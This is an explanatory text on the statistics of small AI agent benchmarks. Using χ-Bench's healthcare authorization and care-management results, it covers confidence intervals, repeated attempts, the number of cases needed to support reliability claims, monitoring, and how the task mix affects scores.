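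The same failures appear in real results. On a test of 20 questions in which models spell out words by calling one tool per letter, Bowyer and colleagues found some normal intervals that extended above 100% or below 0%, and others with zero width. They recommend against using such intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, though they say there is no exact cutoff for safe use.

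### Three alternatives and a worked case

Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in Gemini CLI, solved one of χ-Bench's 75 tasks in all three attempts, so its pass^3 is 1.3%. The normal interval runs from −1.3% to 3.9%, but a pass rate can't be negative. Three other methods of calculating the interval do better.

The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that would make the observed score unsurprising. A rate is in the interval if the score is within 1.96 standard errors of it, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the score. Solving for p gives the following, where s is the score and z is 1.96:

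center = (s + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)

half-width = z × √(s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N²) / (1 + z²/N)

For one pass in 75, the center is 3.7% and the half-width is 3.5 points, so the interval is 0.2% to 7.2%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. It is the "exact" interval given earlier for the healthcare worker who completed 13 of 15 tasks. Its lower limit is the true rate at which an agent would have only a 2.5% chance of passing one task or more. Its upper limit is the rate at which the agent would have only a 2.5% chance of passing one task or fewer:

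lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)^75 = 0.025, so p = 0.03%

upper limit: (1 − p)^75 + 75p(1 − p)^74 = 0.025, so p = 7.2%

This method never covers the true rate less often than promised, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true pass rate was before the test. A flat prior treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. With that prior, c passes in N tasks give a Beta(1 + c, 1 + N − c) distribution for the true rate. For one pass in 75 tasks this is Beta(2, 75), and its middle 95% runs from 0.3% to 7.1%. The interval depends on the prior, which is a common objection to the method, and a flat prior treats a 90% pass rate on χ-Bench as being as likely as a 2% one. Bowyer and colleagues tested the flat prior on simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and it still generally did at least as well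 as the normal method.

The table compares the methods on three pass^3 results. The number of tasks solved three times was zero for GPT-5.4 Mini in Codex, one for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 14 for Opus 4.6.

| Method | 0 of 75 | 1 of 75 | 14 of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −1.3% to 3.9% | 9.8% to 27.5% |
| Published bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4.0% | 10.7% to 28.0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 4.9% | 0.2% to 7.2% | 11.5% to 28.9% |
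| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 4.8% | 0.03% to 7.2% | 10.6% to 29.3% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.03% to 4.7% | 0.3% to 7.1% | 11.5% to 29.0% |

The choice of method hardly matters with 14 passes, but with only one pass, the bootstrap's upper limit is little more than half that of the other methods. Each resample is drawn from the same 75 results, so it can score higher only by including the single solved task more than once. Only about 2% of resamples include it more than three times, so the upper limit is 3/75, or 4.0%.

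Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval. Both need one yes-or-no result per task, so they suit pass^3 but not a pass@1 score averaged over three attempts. For a score well above zero, such as 28.0%, the task-level bootstrap interval is reasonable, though probably slightly too narrow.

### What zero passes allow

In Chen and colleagues' results, five of the 30 configurations have a pass^3 of 0.0%, each with an interval of +0.0 and −0.0. These intervals have no width because every resample of 75 zeros is another 75 zeros, so they don't show that the agents would never solve any similar task three times in a row.

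GPT-5.4 Mini's other results show that this can't be right. It passed 15 of the 75 tasks at least once, including four that it passed in two of three attempts. An agent with a two-in-three chance of passing a task would pass it three times in a row about 30% of the time, so GPT-5.4 Mini could easily have scored above zero on new attempts.

A correct upper limit takes one line of algebra. If the true rate is p, the chance that an agent passes none of N unrelated tasks is (1 − p)^N. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

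(1 − p)^N = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/N)

For 75 tasks, the limit p is 4.8%, so an agent that could reliably handle one case in 21 would still have a 2.5% chance of showing no success. For 25 tasks, p is 13.7%. This matters most in care management, where 28 of the 30 configurations have a pass^3 of zero, because an agent that reliably completes one case in eight could still score zero.

Some evaluators allow a 5% chance instead, because a score of zero can only be too low. The limits are then 3.9% and 11.3%. Dividing three by the number of tasks is a shortcut that gives nearly the same limits.

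An agent with a true success rate of 4.8% would still be useless to a clinic. But the difference between "never succeeds" and "succeeds less than one time in 20" matters when someone compares two weak agents or checks whether a new version has improved.

### Groups of one, two or five tasks

Splitting a benchmark by difficulty or terminal status produces much smaller samples. The table uses the same exact method for an agent that fails every task in a group or passes every one.

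| Tasks in group | Highest plausible rate after no passes | Lowest plausible rate after all passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| 5 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 25 | 13.7% | 86.3% |

A result on one task gives almost no information about an agent's pass rate on similar tasks. Results on two tasks can rule out only extreme pass rates. If an agent passes all five of five tasks, it probably passes about half of similar tasks or more.

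Chen and colleagues divide the UM tasks into 15 groups by starting stage and terminal status. Seven groups contain one task, seven contain two and one contains four. Pooling the 30 configurations adds attempts but no cases, so the 11.1% pass rate on the one pended case that starts at physician review can't show that pended cases are easier at that stage.

Pooled results can still support a claim about a small group of tasks when the result is the same on every task. Agents passed only ten of 450 attempts at the five PA tasks that need more evidence. Even if all ten passes were on one task, the pass rate on that task would be only 11%, so all five cases were hard for this set of agents. The exact method gives a lower bound of about 48% for the share of similar cases that would be equally hard. Five tasks can support that claim, but not the much stronger claim that agents can't do this kind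 of work.

Small groups also produce extreme pass rates by chance. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing every UM task, whatever the stage or status, and attempts each one once. On average, ten or eleven of the 15 groups would have a pass rate of 0%, and one or two would have 100%. A reader could easily conclude that the agent is excellent at one kind of case and very poor at another, even though its chance of passing is the same for both.

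Formal tests have the same problem when someone runs many of them. A test at the usual 5% level finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none. If someone runs m independent tests where no difference exists, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95^m

With 15 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding is 54%. Chen and colleagues report pass rates for 32 distinct groups across their tables, and 32 tests would raise that chance to about 81%. This is only a rough guide because the groups overlap, so their results are not independent. The expected number of false findings is 32 × 0.05, or 1.6, whether or not the results are independent. Repeating the tests for each of the 30 configurations would produce about 48 false findings.

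The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 32 groups, each test would have to meet a 0.16% level, and each confidence interval would be about 60% wider. Small groups can rarely meet that standard. A better approach is to choose two or three comparisons before seeing the results, such as approvals against denials, and treat any other difference as a hypothesis to test in the next benchmark.

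A pattern across several groups can be more convincing than the result in any one group. At all five starting stages in UM, agents passed approvals more often than denials. If neither were harder, all five differences would go in the same direction only one time in 16 (about 6%). That is suggestive, but it just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and someone could notice the pattern only after seeing the table.

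### These tasks, or tasks like them

All of these intervals include the uncertainty in generalizing to cases outside the benchmark. There is much less uncertainty about how well an agent does on these 75 tasks alone.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

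For benchmark accuracy, the only error comes from agents behaving differently from one attempt to the next. Opus 4.6 had mixed results on only 15 tasks. Each task that it passed once or twice in three attempts contributes a variance of 1/9, and the other 60 contribute nothing:

SE = √(15 × 1/9) / 75 = 1.7 points

The leading score of 28.0% therefore has a margin of ±3.4 points as a measure of performance on these tasks, and about ±9 points on similar ones. More attempts at the same tasks would shrink the first margin toward zero but the second only slightly.

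The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can change a conclusion. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary, says that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model may be better at the questions in the benchmark without being better at questions of that kind in general. The summary also warns that applying the simple formula, with its square root of N, to benchmark accuracy produces intervals that are too wide.

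Two tests with the same average score can differ in their main source of uncertainty. Keller and colleagues analyzed 22 models on three question sets. In one set, a group of models averaged about 83% both on reading small tables and on spotting invalid arguments. On the table problems, their results varied less between attempts at the same question than on the argument problems, but more from question to question. An evaluator would therefore learn more about the table problems by adding new questions than by repeating the same ones.

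Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which is closely related to the item response models described earlier. It treats the log-odds of a pass as the agent's ability plus an effect for each question, and assumes that the question effects come from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. In their tests, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did. The gain depends on these extra assumptions, and a bell curve might fit the question effects badly on χ-Bench, where every configuration failed the same 17 of the 75 tasks in all 90 attempts.

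The quantity that matters depends on the decision. A developer checking whether an update broke anything can treat the tasks as fixed, but an insurer deciding whether to use an agent needs the wider interval, because the agent will handle cases other than these 75 invented ones.

### Tasks that share a source

The standard error formula assumes unrelated tasks. Two tasks built on the same policy or template are likely to succeed or fail together, so the second adds less information than the first. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

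design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks from each source, and ρ is the correlation between results on tasks from the same source. Dividing the total number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of unrelated tasks that would be equally informative.

Qiu (2026) tested this in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, using grade-school math problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten versions of each, it was 9.2 points. Results on problems from the same template had a correlation of 0.74, so the design effect was about 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised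 this to 85%, which is still too low because ten templates are too few to show how much templates vary.

χ-Bench has some overlap of this kind. Rotator cuff repair, lumbar fusion, a toe-joint operation and the drug rituximab each appear both among the nine PA tasks that no agent solved and among the six unsolved UM tasks. If every task in the benchmark had one such partner and ρ were 0.5, the margin on the leading score would grow from ±9 to ±11 points. The true correlation could be much lower, since the clinic's work and the insurer's work differ even when the procedure is the same. In Qiu's analysis of coding tasks, the typical correlation between tasks from the same software project was only about 0.04.

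The effect is likely to be larger in benchmarks that vary a base case. InsClaimBench's 3,780 insurance claims come from 375 families, or about ten per family. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, they would provide about as much information as 680 unrelated claims. Designers can estimate the correlation from earlier agents' results on the same tasks, though Qiu found that it varies from one agent to another.

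### When nobody drew the tasks at random

A more basic objection is that standard errors come from the theory of random sampling, but designers of these benchmarks choose their tasks deliberately. Chen and colleagues, for example, chose the final 75 tasks in χ-Bench partly for balance. Nobody has a list of all authorization cases from which to draw a random sample.

Random selection is possible when a larger set already exists. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, built a benchmark from parts of existing ones, including 50 of the 500 tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They model their tasks as a uniform random sample from a larger benchmark, which gives an interval a precise meaning: it estimates the score on the full set. The standard error also gets smaller as the sample takes up more of the full set:

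SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − n/M)

Here n is the number of tasks sampled and M is the number in the full set. When n equals M, the sampling error disappears, as it does for benchmark accuracy. GPT-5 scored 36.0 ± 0.73 on the 50 coding tasks in the main setting, where 0.73 is the standard deviation over three repeat runs. That figure doesn't include the error from the choice of tasks, which is about 6.4 points by the formula, almost nine times as large.

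Chen and colleagues balanced their selection of 75 tasks from the 172 candidates that passed the automatic gates. The leading score therefore can't be treated as an estimate of performance on all 172 to within about ±7 points, as it could if they had drawn the tasks at random. Selection by rank causes a clearer problem. In *FLYAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) started with 314 fruit-fly genes that met their requirements, ranked them by how many facts an agent could recover from the available papers, and kept the top 100. They report bootstrap intervals over those genes, but the intervals don't apply to the other 214, which were left out because they had fewer recoverable facts.

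For hand-picked tasks, an interval can only estimate how much the score would change if the same people made a new set of tasks by the same method. Read this way, χ-Bench's interval of 19.6% to 36.9% is a plausible range for Opus 4.6's score on a second χ-Bench built from the same handbook with the same pipeline and balancing. The range may be slightly too wide, because ordinary resampling lets the number of tasks per domain vary, while a second version would also have exactly 25. Fixing that number narrows the margin only from 9.0 to 8.7 points.

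The interval does not account for differences between the benchmark and real work. If the selection favored unusually difficult cases, every set of tasks chosen the same way would give too low a score, and the interval would be centered too low. Adding tasks would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the success rate in a real office.

Automatically generating tasks has the same limit. *NETARENA* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) generates computer-network problems on demand and checks the answers in a network emulator. Agents' confidence intervals overlapped by as much as 85% with fewer than 200 problems, but the overlap fell to zero with more than 4,000. Those narrow intervals apply only to problems from that generator. A generator of insurance cases could produce equally precise scores, but someone would still have to show that its cases resemble the ones insurers receive.

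## Repeated attempts and claims of reliability

Chen and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 three times on each of 75 tasks. Those 225 attempts provide about as much information as single attempts at 96 unrelated tasks.

### Two sources of variation

A score varies for two reasons. Some tasks are harder for an agent than others, so a different set of tasks would give a different average. The agent may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller shows how the two combine:

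Var(score) = (B + W/K) / N

Here N is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts at each. B is the variance in the agent's true pass rate across tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Adding attempts reduces only the W/K term, while adding tasks reduces the whole expression.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides evaluation noise into data noise and prediction noise, and points out that rerunning the same questions measures only prediction noise.

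The published totals give both parts for Opus 4.6. Each of its 15 tasks with mixed results has a sample variance of 1/3, and the other 60 have none, so W is 15 × 1/3 / 75, or 0.067. Variation between attempts therefore contributes 0.067 / 3, or 0.022, of the 0.157 variance in the task averages, which leaves 0.135 for B. The formula then gives the standard error for other designs:

| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error (points) |
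|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1 | 75 | 5.2 |
| 75 | 3 | 225 | 4.6 |
| 75 | 10 | 750 | 4.3 |
| 75 | Unlimited | – | 4.2 |
| 96 | 1 | 96 | 4.6 |
| 225 | 1 | 225 | 3.0 |

Treating the 225 attempts as independent means using the last row when the second row applies. Miller advises against adding more attempts once W/K is well below B. In his example, true pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so W is twice B. A second attempt then cuts the variance by a third, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

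Repeating a task is much cheaper than building a new one. χ-Bench cost about $400 per finished task to build, and another attempt by Opus 4.6 costs $6.47. Repeated attempts are also the only way to find out whether an agent is consistent.

### Two patterns behind similar scores

With exactly three attempts per task, pass@3 minus pass^3 is the share of tasks with mixed results. Two of the best domain scores in χ-Bench differ greatly in this respect:

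| Configuration (both in Claude Code) | Domain | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UM | 41.3% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | CM | 32.0% | 64.0% | 8.0% |

Each domain has 25 tasks, so these percentages determine how many tasks each agent passed 0, 1, 2 or 3 times. In UM, Opus 4.6 passed 31 of 75 attempts. It passed 11 tasks at least once and 10 of them all three times. Those 10 account for 30 passes, so it passed the eleventh task once.

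In CM, Opus 4.7 passed 24 attempts across 16 tasks. It solved two of those tasks on all three attempts, four twice and ten once.

The table compares these counts with what an agent would produce on average if it had the same chance of passing every task.

| Passes out of 3 | Opus 4.6 in UM | If every task had a 41.3% chance | Opus 4.7 in CM | If every task had a 32.0% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
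| 3 | 10 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 7.5 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.7 | 10 | 11.1 |
| 0 | 14 | 5.0 | 9 | 7.9 |

Opus 4.7's results in CM are close to those of an agent with a 32% chance of passing on every patient. In UM, by contrast, Opus 4.6 nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task.

The variance of the task averages is 0.234 in UM and 0.093 in CM, which gives standard errors of √(0.234 / 25), or 9.7 points, and √(0.093 / 25), or 6.1 points. The less consistent agent, in CM, has the more precise score because each new attempt at a task provides information that the previous one did not. Unlimited attempts would reduce the standard error to about 3.5 points in CM but only to 9.6 in UM.

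*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation, B / (B + W), the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. It is about 0.95 for Opus 4.6 in UM, where the 75 attempts are equivalent to about 26 independent tests, and about 0.14 for Opus 4.7 in CM, where they are equivalent to about 58.

For an insurer, the UM pattern means that running the agent again on a failed case will not produce a success. But the failures are repeatable, so a developer can study them, and the insurer could give the agent only the kinds of request it handles well. Those kinds are hard to identify from only ten successes and 14 failures, and a rule that fits these 24 tasks might fail on new ones.

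The CM pattern makes sorting cases in advance much less useful. If the agent's chance of success is similar for every patient, a supervisor can't tell which calls will go well and has to check all of them. Retrying doesn't help much either, because the 64% figure applies only if each attempt starts fresh, and a real patient who felt pressured in the first call will remember it in the second.

Inconsistency depends on the work as well as the model. Opus 4.6 had mixed results on one UM task and 11 CM tasks. A language model plays the patient in CM, so some of the variation may come from the patient's replies rather than the agent. But conversation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 had mixed results on nine of the 25 UM tasks.

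### How much agents vary in other tests

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency directly. They ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks from the benchmark GAIA and on the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that have no known errors. Their measure of outcome consistency is:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

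Here p is the share of a task's attempts that pass. A task that an agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. On the χ-Bench results above, C is 0.96 for Opus 4.6 in UM and 0.50 for Opus 4.7 in CM. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would average 0.33 with three attempts per task, because all three attempts sometimes have the same result by chance. An agent that failed everything would score 1, so C is only useful alongside the pass rate.

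Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with measures covering rephrased instructions, tool faults and the agent's confidence in its own work. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The newest models in the study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the trend may not hold for later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

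Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 setups ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a setup's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation because small numerical differences in the computation remain. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. On a benchmark of 75 tasks, the same inconsistency would make scores vary about 2.6 times as much.

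Two other projects measured the gap between occasional and consistent success. *MultiVerse* (2026) tested 12 models in five harnesses on 396 tool-use tasks. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Li (2026) asked a company's document-search system 739 questions, ten times each, and checked whether it found the right page. The table shows their results and those of two of the coding setups.

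| System tested | Attempts counted | Average success | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| 12 models, tool use | 3 | 49.2% | 65.6% | 32.9% |
| Document search | 10 | – | 69.4% | 50.9% |

The gap between the last two columns grows with the number of attempts, so only rows with the same number are directly comparable.

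An agent can pass about the same number of tasks in each run without passing the same tasks. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), three runs with the same setup passed 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks, but 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs. The totals stayed close because the changes nearly canceled out. This was partly luck, since that many changes would normally move the total by two or three tasks. A clinic that saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the agent was handling the same cases each time.

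Variation between repeated attempts can be concentrated in a few tasks. In *ContractBench* (2026), eight of the 33 tasks produced most of the variation, and the other 25 gave nearly the same result every time. The amount of variation also differs between models. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 either passed every attempt or failed every attempt on 93% of tasks, compared with 78–79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o.

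Harder tasks can make success less repeatable. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted the planning and optimization problems in *ORAgentBench* (2026) three times each. It solved 18 of 32 Easy tasks at least once and 7 in all three attempts. On Hard tasks, it solved 11 of 34 at least once but only 1 in all three attempts. With a single attempt per task, several of the Hard tasks it solved inconsistently would have counted as evidence that it could do hard work.

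Some apparent inconsistency in an agent's results comes from the grader. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of online medical consultations, had its grader score the same saved consultations three times. Between 90.2% and 94.0% of cases kept the same overall verdict, so the verdict changed in up to a tenth of cases even though the agent's work had not.

Repeated attempts also cannot show the effect of conditions that stay the same across them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that computing resources alone can shift coding scores by more than the few points that often separate leading models. χ-Bench gave every attempt two processor cores and four gigabytes of memory, so its three attempts could not show how much those limits affected scores.

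### Full queues and paired agents

Two of χ-Bench's most striking results come from much smaller experiments than the main one. In one of these, which put all 25 cases of a domain into one session, Chen and colleagues ran only three sessions for each combination of configuration and domain.

| Configuration | Domain | One case per session | 25 cases in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | PA | 29.3% | 8.0% |
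| GPT-5.5 in Codex | UM | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | CM | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | PA | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | UM | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | CM | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| Average | | 22.7% | 3.8% |

The 3.8% average is 17 passes in 450 cases, but those cases come from only 18 sessions. Cases in one session share a history, so one bad decision about how to organize the work can cause many of them to fail. In the sessions that Chen and colleagues inspected, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at once. *No Reset* (2026), a study of agents that work through sequences of tasks, accounts for this dependence between tasks by resampling whole sequences rather than single tasks when it computes confidence intervals. Resampling χ-Bench by session would leave three observations per row, too few for a useful interval.

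The direction of the effect is still convincing, because the pass rate fell in all six rows, by 16 to 29 points in every row except the one that started near zero. But 18 sessions can't establish how large the drop would be with other agents or other instructions, such as an order to finish each case before opening the next.

Filling the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, doesn't explain the drop. Codex filled its window about five times per PA session and had to summarize earlier work each time. Claude Code used at most about 70% of its window on average, but the two agents completed a similar number of cases.

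The 8.0% in PA is puzzling because Chen and colleagues also report that neither agent submitted any authorizations in these sessions. If so, the passes probably came from cases where the agent should gather more evidence before submitting. An agent that left such a case unsubmitted because it was overwhelmed might then have passed as if it had chosen to wait.

In the paired experiment, GPT-5.5 played both the clinic and the insurer on 23 PA tasks. Its score fell to zero, from 30.4% when it played only the clinic's agent. Chen and colleagues report that two cases were never submitted, 18 stalled before the insurer's physician reached a decision, and five failed the final judgment. Those counts add up to 25, not 23, so either the categories overlap or one count is wrong.

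Both agents had to succeed for a case to pass, which makes a score of zero less surprising. GPT-5.5 passed 32.0% of UM attempts when it worked alone. If the two sides succeeded independently at these rates, a pair would pass 9.7% of cases (0.304 × 0.32), and one run through 23 cases would produce no passes about 10% of the time. The comparison is rough because the UM tasks use different cases and often start partway through the review. The 18 stalled cases are better evidence of a problem in the joint process than the score of zero.

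### What it takes to demonstrate high reliability

To support a vendor's claim that an agent handles at least 95% of cases correctly, with 95% confidence, the agent must pass 59 independent cases without a failure. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass N independent cases in a row with probability 0.95^N, which first falls below 5% at N = 59. The same calculation gives 299 cases for a claim of 99% and 2,995 for a claim of 99.9%.

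A single failure raises the requirement considerably. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests controllers trained by trial and error, uses the exact binomial method to calculate how many cases are necessary when some fail. At 95% confidence, the method gives:

| Claimed reliability | No failures | 1 failure | 2 failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 76 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
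| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

A single χ-Bench domain has 25 tasks, too few to support a claim of even 90% reliability. The full benchmark could support a claim of 95% reliability if an agent passed all 75 tasks, but with one failure, the same claim would require 93 tasks. Even a perfect score on 75 tasks could not support a claim of 99% reliability.

Large test sets can also be too small to support stricter reliability claims. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful outputs. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a claimed failure rate below 1%, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small to support one below 0.1%.

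An agent's true reliability has to be much higher than the claimed rate for it to have a good chance of proving the claim. An agent with a true reliability of 99% would pass 59 cases in a row only 55% of the time. Grading errors make this harder. If χ-Bench's judge wrongly failed 2% of correct cases, a perfect agent would be graded as passing all 75 tasks only about 22% of the time.

Repeated attempts at the same cases can't replace new cases. Suppose an agent always fails one kind of request, which makes up 10% of an insurer's work, and handles all others correctly. A benchmark of 20 randomly chosen cases would contain none of that kind about 12% of the time. Running those 20 cases three times each would then give 60 passes in 60 attempts, although the agent's true reliability is 90%. With 59 different cases, the chance of missing the problem would be about 0.2%.

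Refuting a claim of high reliability takes far fewer cases. An agent that is right 95% of the time would fail four or more of 25 cases only about 3% of the time, so four failures are enough to reject a claim of 95% reliability at the usual 5% significance level. On 75 cases, eight failures are enough, and Opus 4.6 averaged 54 per run.

Faulty tasks could not have caused a result that poor. Even if all 17 tasks that no configuration solved had bad answer keys, removing them would raise Opus 4.6's score from 28% to only 36%. A vendor could still argue that a particular clinic's cases are much easier, but it would need evidence from those cases.

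A few dozen tasks can therefore show that an agent is not ready to work unsupervised, but they can show that it is ready only if the claimed reliability is modest and the agent's result is nearly perfect.

### Whether monitoring can supply the rest

One reply is that a company can use a benchmark only to screen out poor agents, then deploy a promising one and monitor how it performs. Live work provides more cases, and more varied ones, than a small benchmark, in the proportions the company actually receives. An insurer with 300 suitable requests a week would have enough cases to test a claim of 99% reliability in that time.

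Collecting this evidence, however, exposes real people to the agent's mistakes. If its true reliability is 95%, about 15 of the first 299 cases will go wrong. That may be acceptable if the mistakes are errors on forms that staff can correct the next day, but not if they are wrongly denied cancer treatments.

A company that measures an agent's reliability by counting complaints will overestimate it, because a patient may appeal a wrong denial but nobody is likely to complain about a wrong approval. The company needs experts to recheck a random sample of cases, including ones that seemed to go well. If those experts catch only half of the errors, finding none in 299 cases supports a claim of about 98% reliability, not 99%.

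Human approval can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a rule that lets an agent act alone after a reviewer approves ten of its runs in a row. A rejection resets the count to zero. Ten successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Restarting the count makes the rule even weaker, because an agent that is right 90% of the time will get ten approvals in a row after about 19 cases on average. If the reviewer was catching the bad cases, the clean run reflects the reviewer's work, and the rule then removes the reviewer from the process.

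The company would have a sounder record if it included every case from a fixed starting date and counted each of the reviewer's corrections as a failure. It would also have to keep the model, harness and instructions the same, since results from an old version are only weak evidence about a new one.

Some companies may prefer to build a growing test set from live failures. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a method in which experts turn each production failure into a permanent test case, and the agent must pass repeated attempts before a new version goes live. This helps keep old mistakes from returning, but it doesn't estimate how often new ones will occur, because the set contains only cases that an earlier version failed.

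Companies should also set a minimum acceptable result before testing, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends. The paper also recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable when it works alone.

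The argument for monitoring is strongest when an agent can work in parallel with staff. An insurer could have the agent review incoming requests while employees decide the same cases without seeing its answers. If the insurer sent out only the employees' decisions, it would collect hundreds of independent cases without exposing patients to the agent's errors, but it would have to pay for both reviews.

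Parallel testing works for reading files and applying policy, but not for live conversations. An agent can't practice getting a patient's consent on a call that a nurse is making. To test this skill, a company has to use simulated patients or let the agent speak to real ones under close supervision.

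## How the mix of tasks changes the score

The 30 agent configurations in χ-Bench's results passed 18.7% of their attempts at insurance reviews (UM). If 90% of those cases had called for approval and 10% for denial, the agents would have scored about 29.5% without doing better on either kind of case.

### Scores as weighted averages

An overall score is an average of the pass rates in each stratum (a group of tasks with the same label), weighted by the stratum's share of the tasks:

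overall score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is a pass rate and each w is a share, and the shares add up to 1. For χ-Bench's UM approvals, denials, pends and one case where coverage is not required, in that order, the pooled pass rates give:

(9 × 30.9% + 10 × 17.3% + 5 × 3.1% + 1 × 0%) / 25 = 18.7%

Reweighting keeps the pass rate for each case outcome but changes each outcome's share of the tasks. With 90% approvals and 10% denials, the overall pass rate is 0.9 × 30.9% + 0.1 × 17.3%, or 29.5%.

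Moving weight from one stratum to another changes the score by the weight moved times the difference between their pass rates. For example, shifting 10% of the weight from pends to approvals adds 2.8 points. The pooled UM score is a weighted average, so no mix of these four endings could raise it above 30.9%, the highest pass rate among them. The low score therefore comes from both the mix and the agents' poor results on every kind of case.

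### Four ways to choose the mix

A representative mix has the same proportions of tasks as real work, so its overall score estimates the share of cases that an agent would handle correctly. An insurer needs that figure to plan how much checking its staff must do. But a representative mix contains few rare cases. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurers' version of the US program for older people, fully or partly denied 7.7% of prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). A random sample of 25 such requests would contain no denials about 13% of the time. An agent that approved everything would match the plans' decisions in 92% of cases, so a high score on a representative set is weak evidence that an agent can recognize a request that should be denied.

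A balanced mix has a similar number of tasks in each stratum, so designers can measure each stratum about equally well. Chen and colleagues balanced χ-Bench's final selection in this way and included all four UM endings so that the set would not favor one decision. The average score on a balanced set does not describe any real office, so using it as a forecast is a mistake.

Balancing several features at once is also difficult with 25 tasks per domain. In care management (CM), 15 of the 25 patients are Refusing and three are Engaged. Agents passed 6.5% of all CM attempts. If 15 patients were Engaged and three were Refusing, the same pass rates for each patient type would give an overall rate of 9.9%.

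Designers can also give extra weight to hard or costly cases to test how agents perform on them. Chen and colleagues call χ-Bench "intentionally a stress test" and started more of the UM tasks at complex stages of review. Those stages were not always harder for agents. Without the four peer-to-peer tasks, the pooled UM score would have been lower, at 11.7%.

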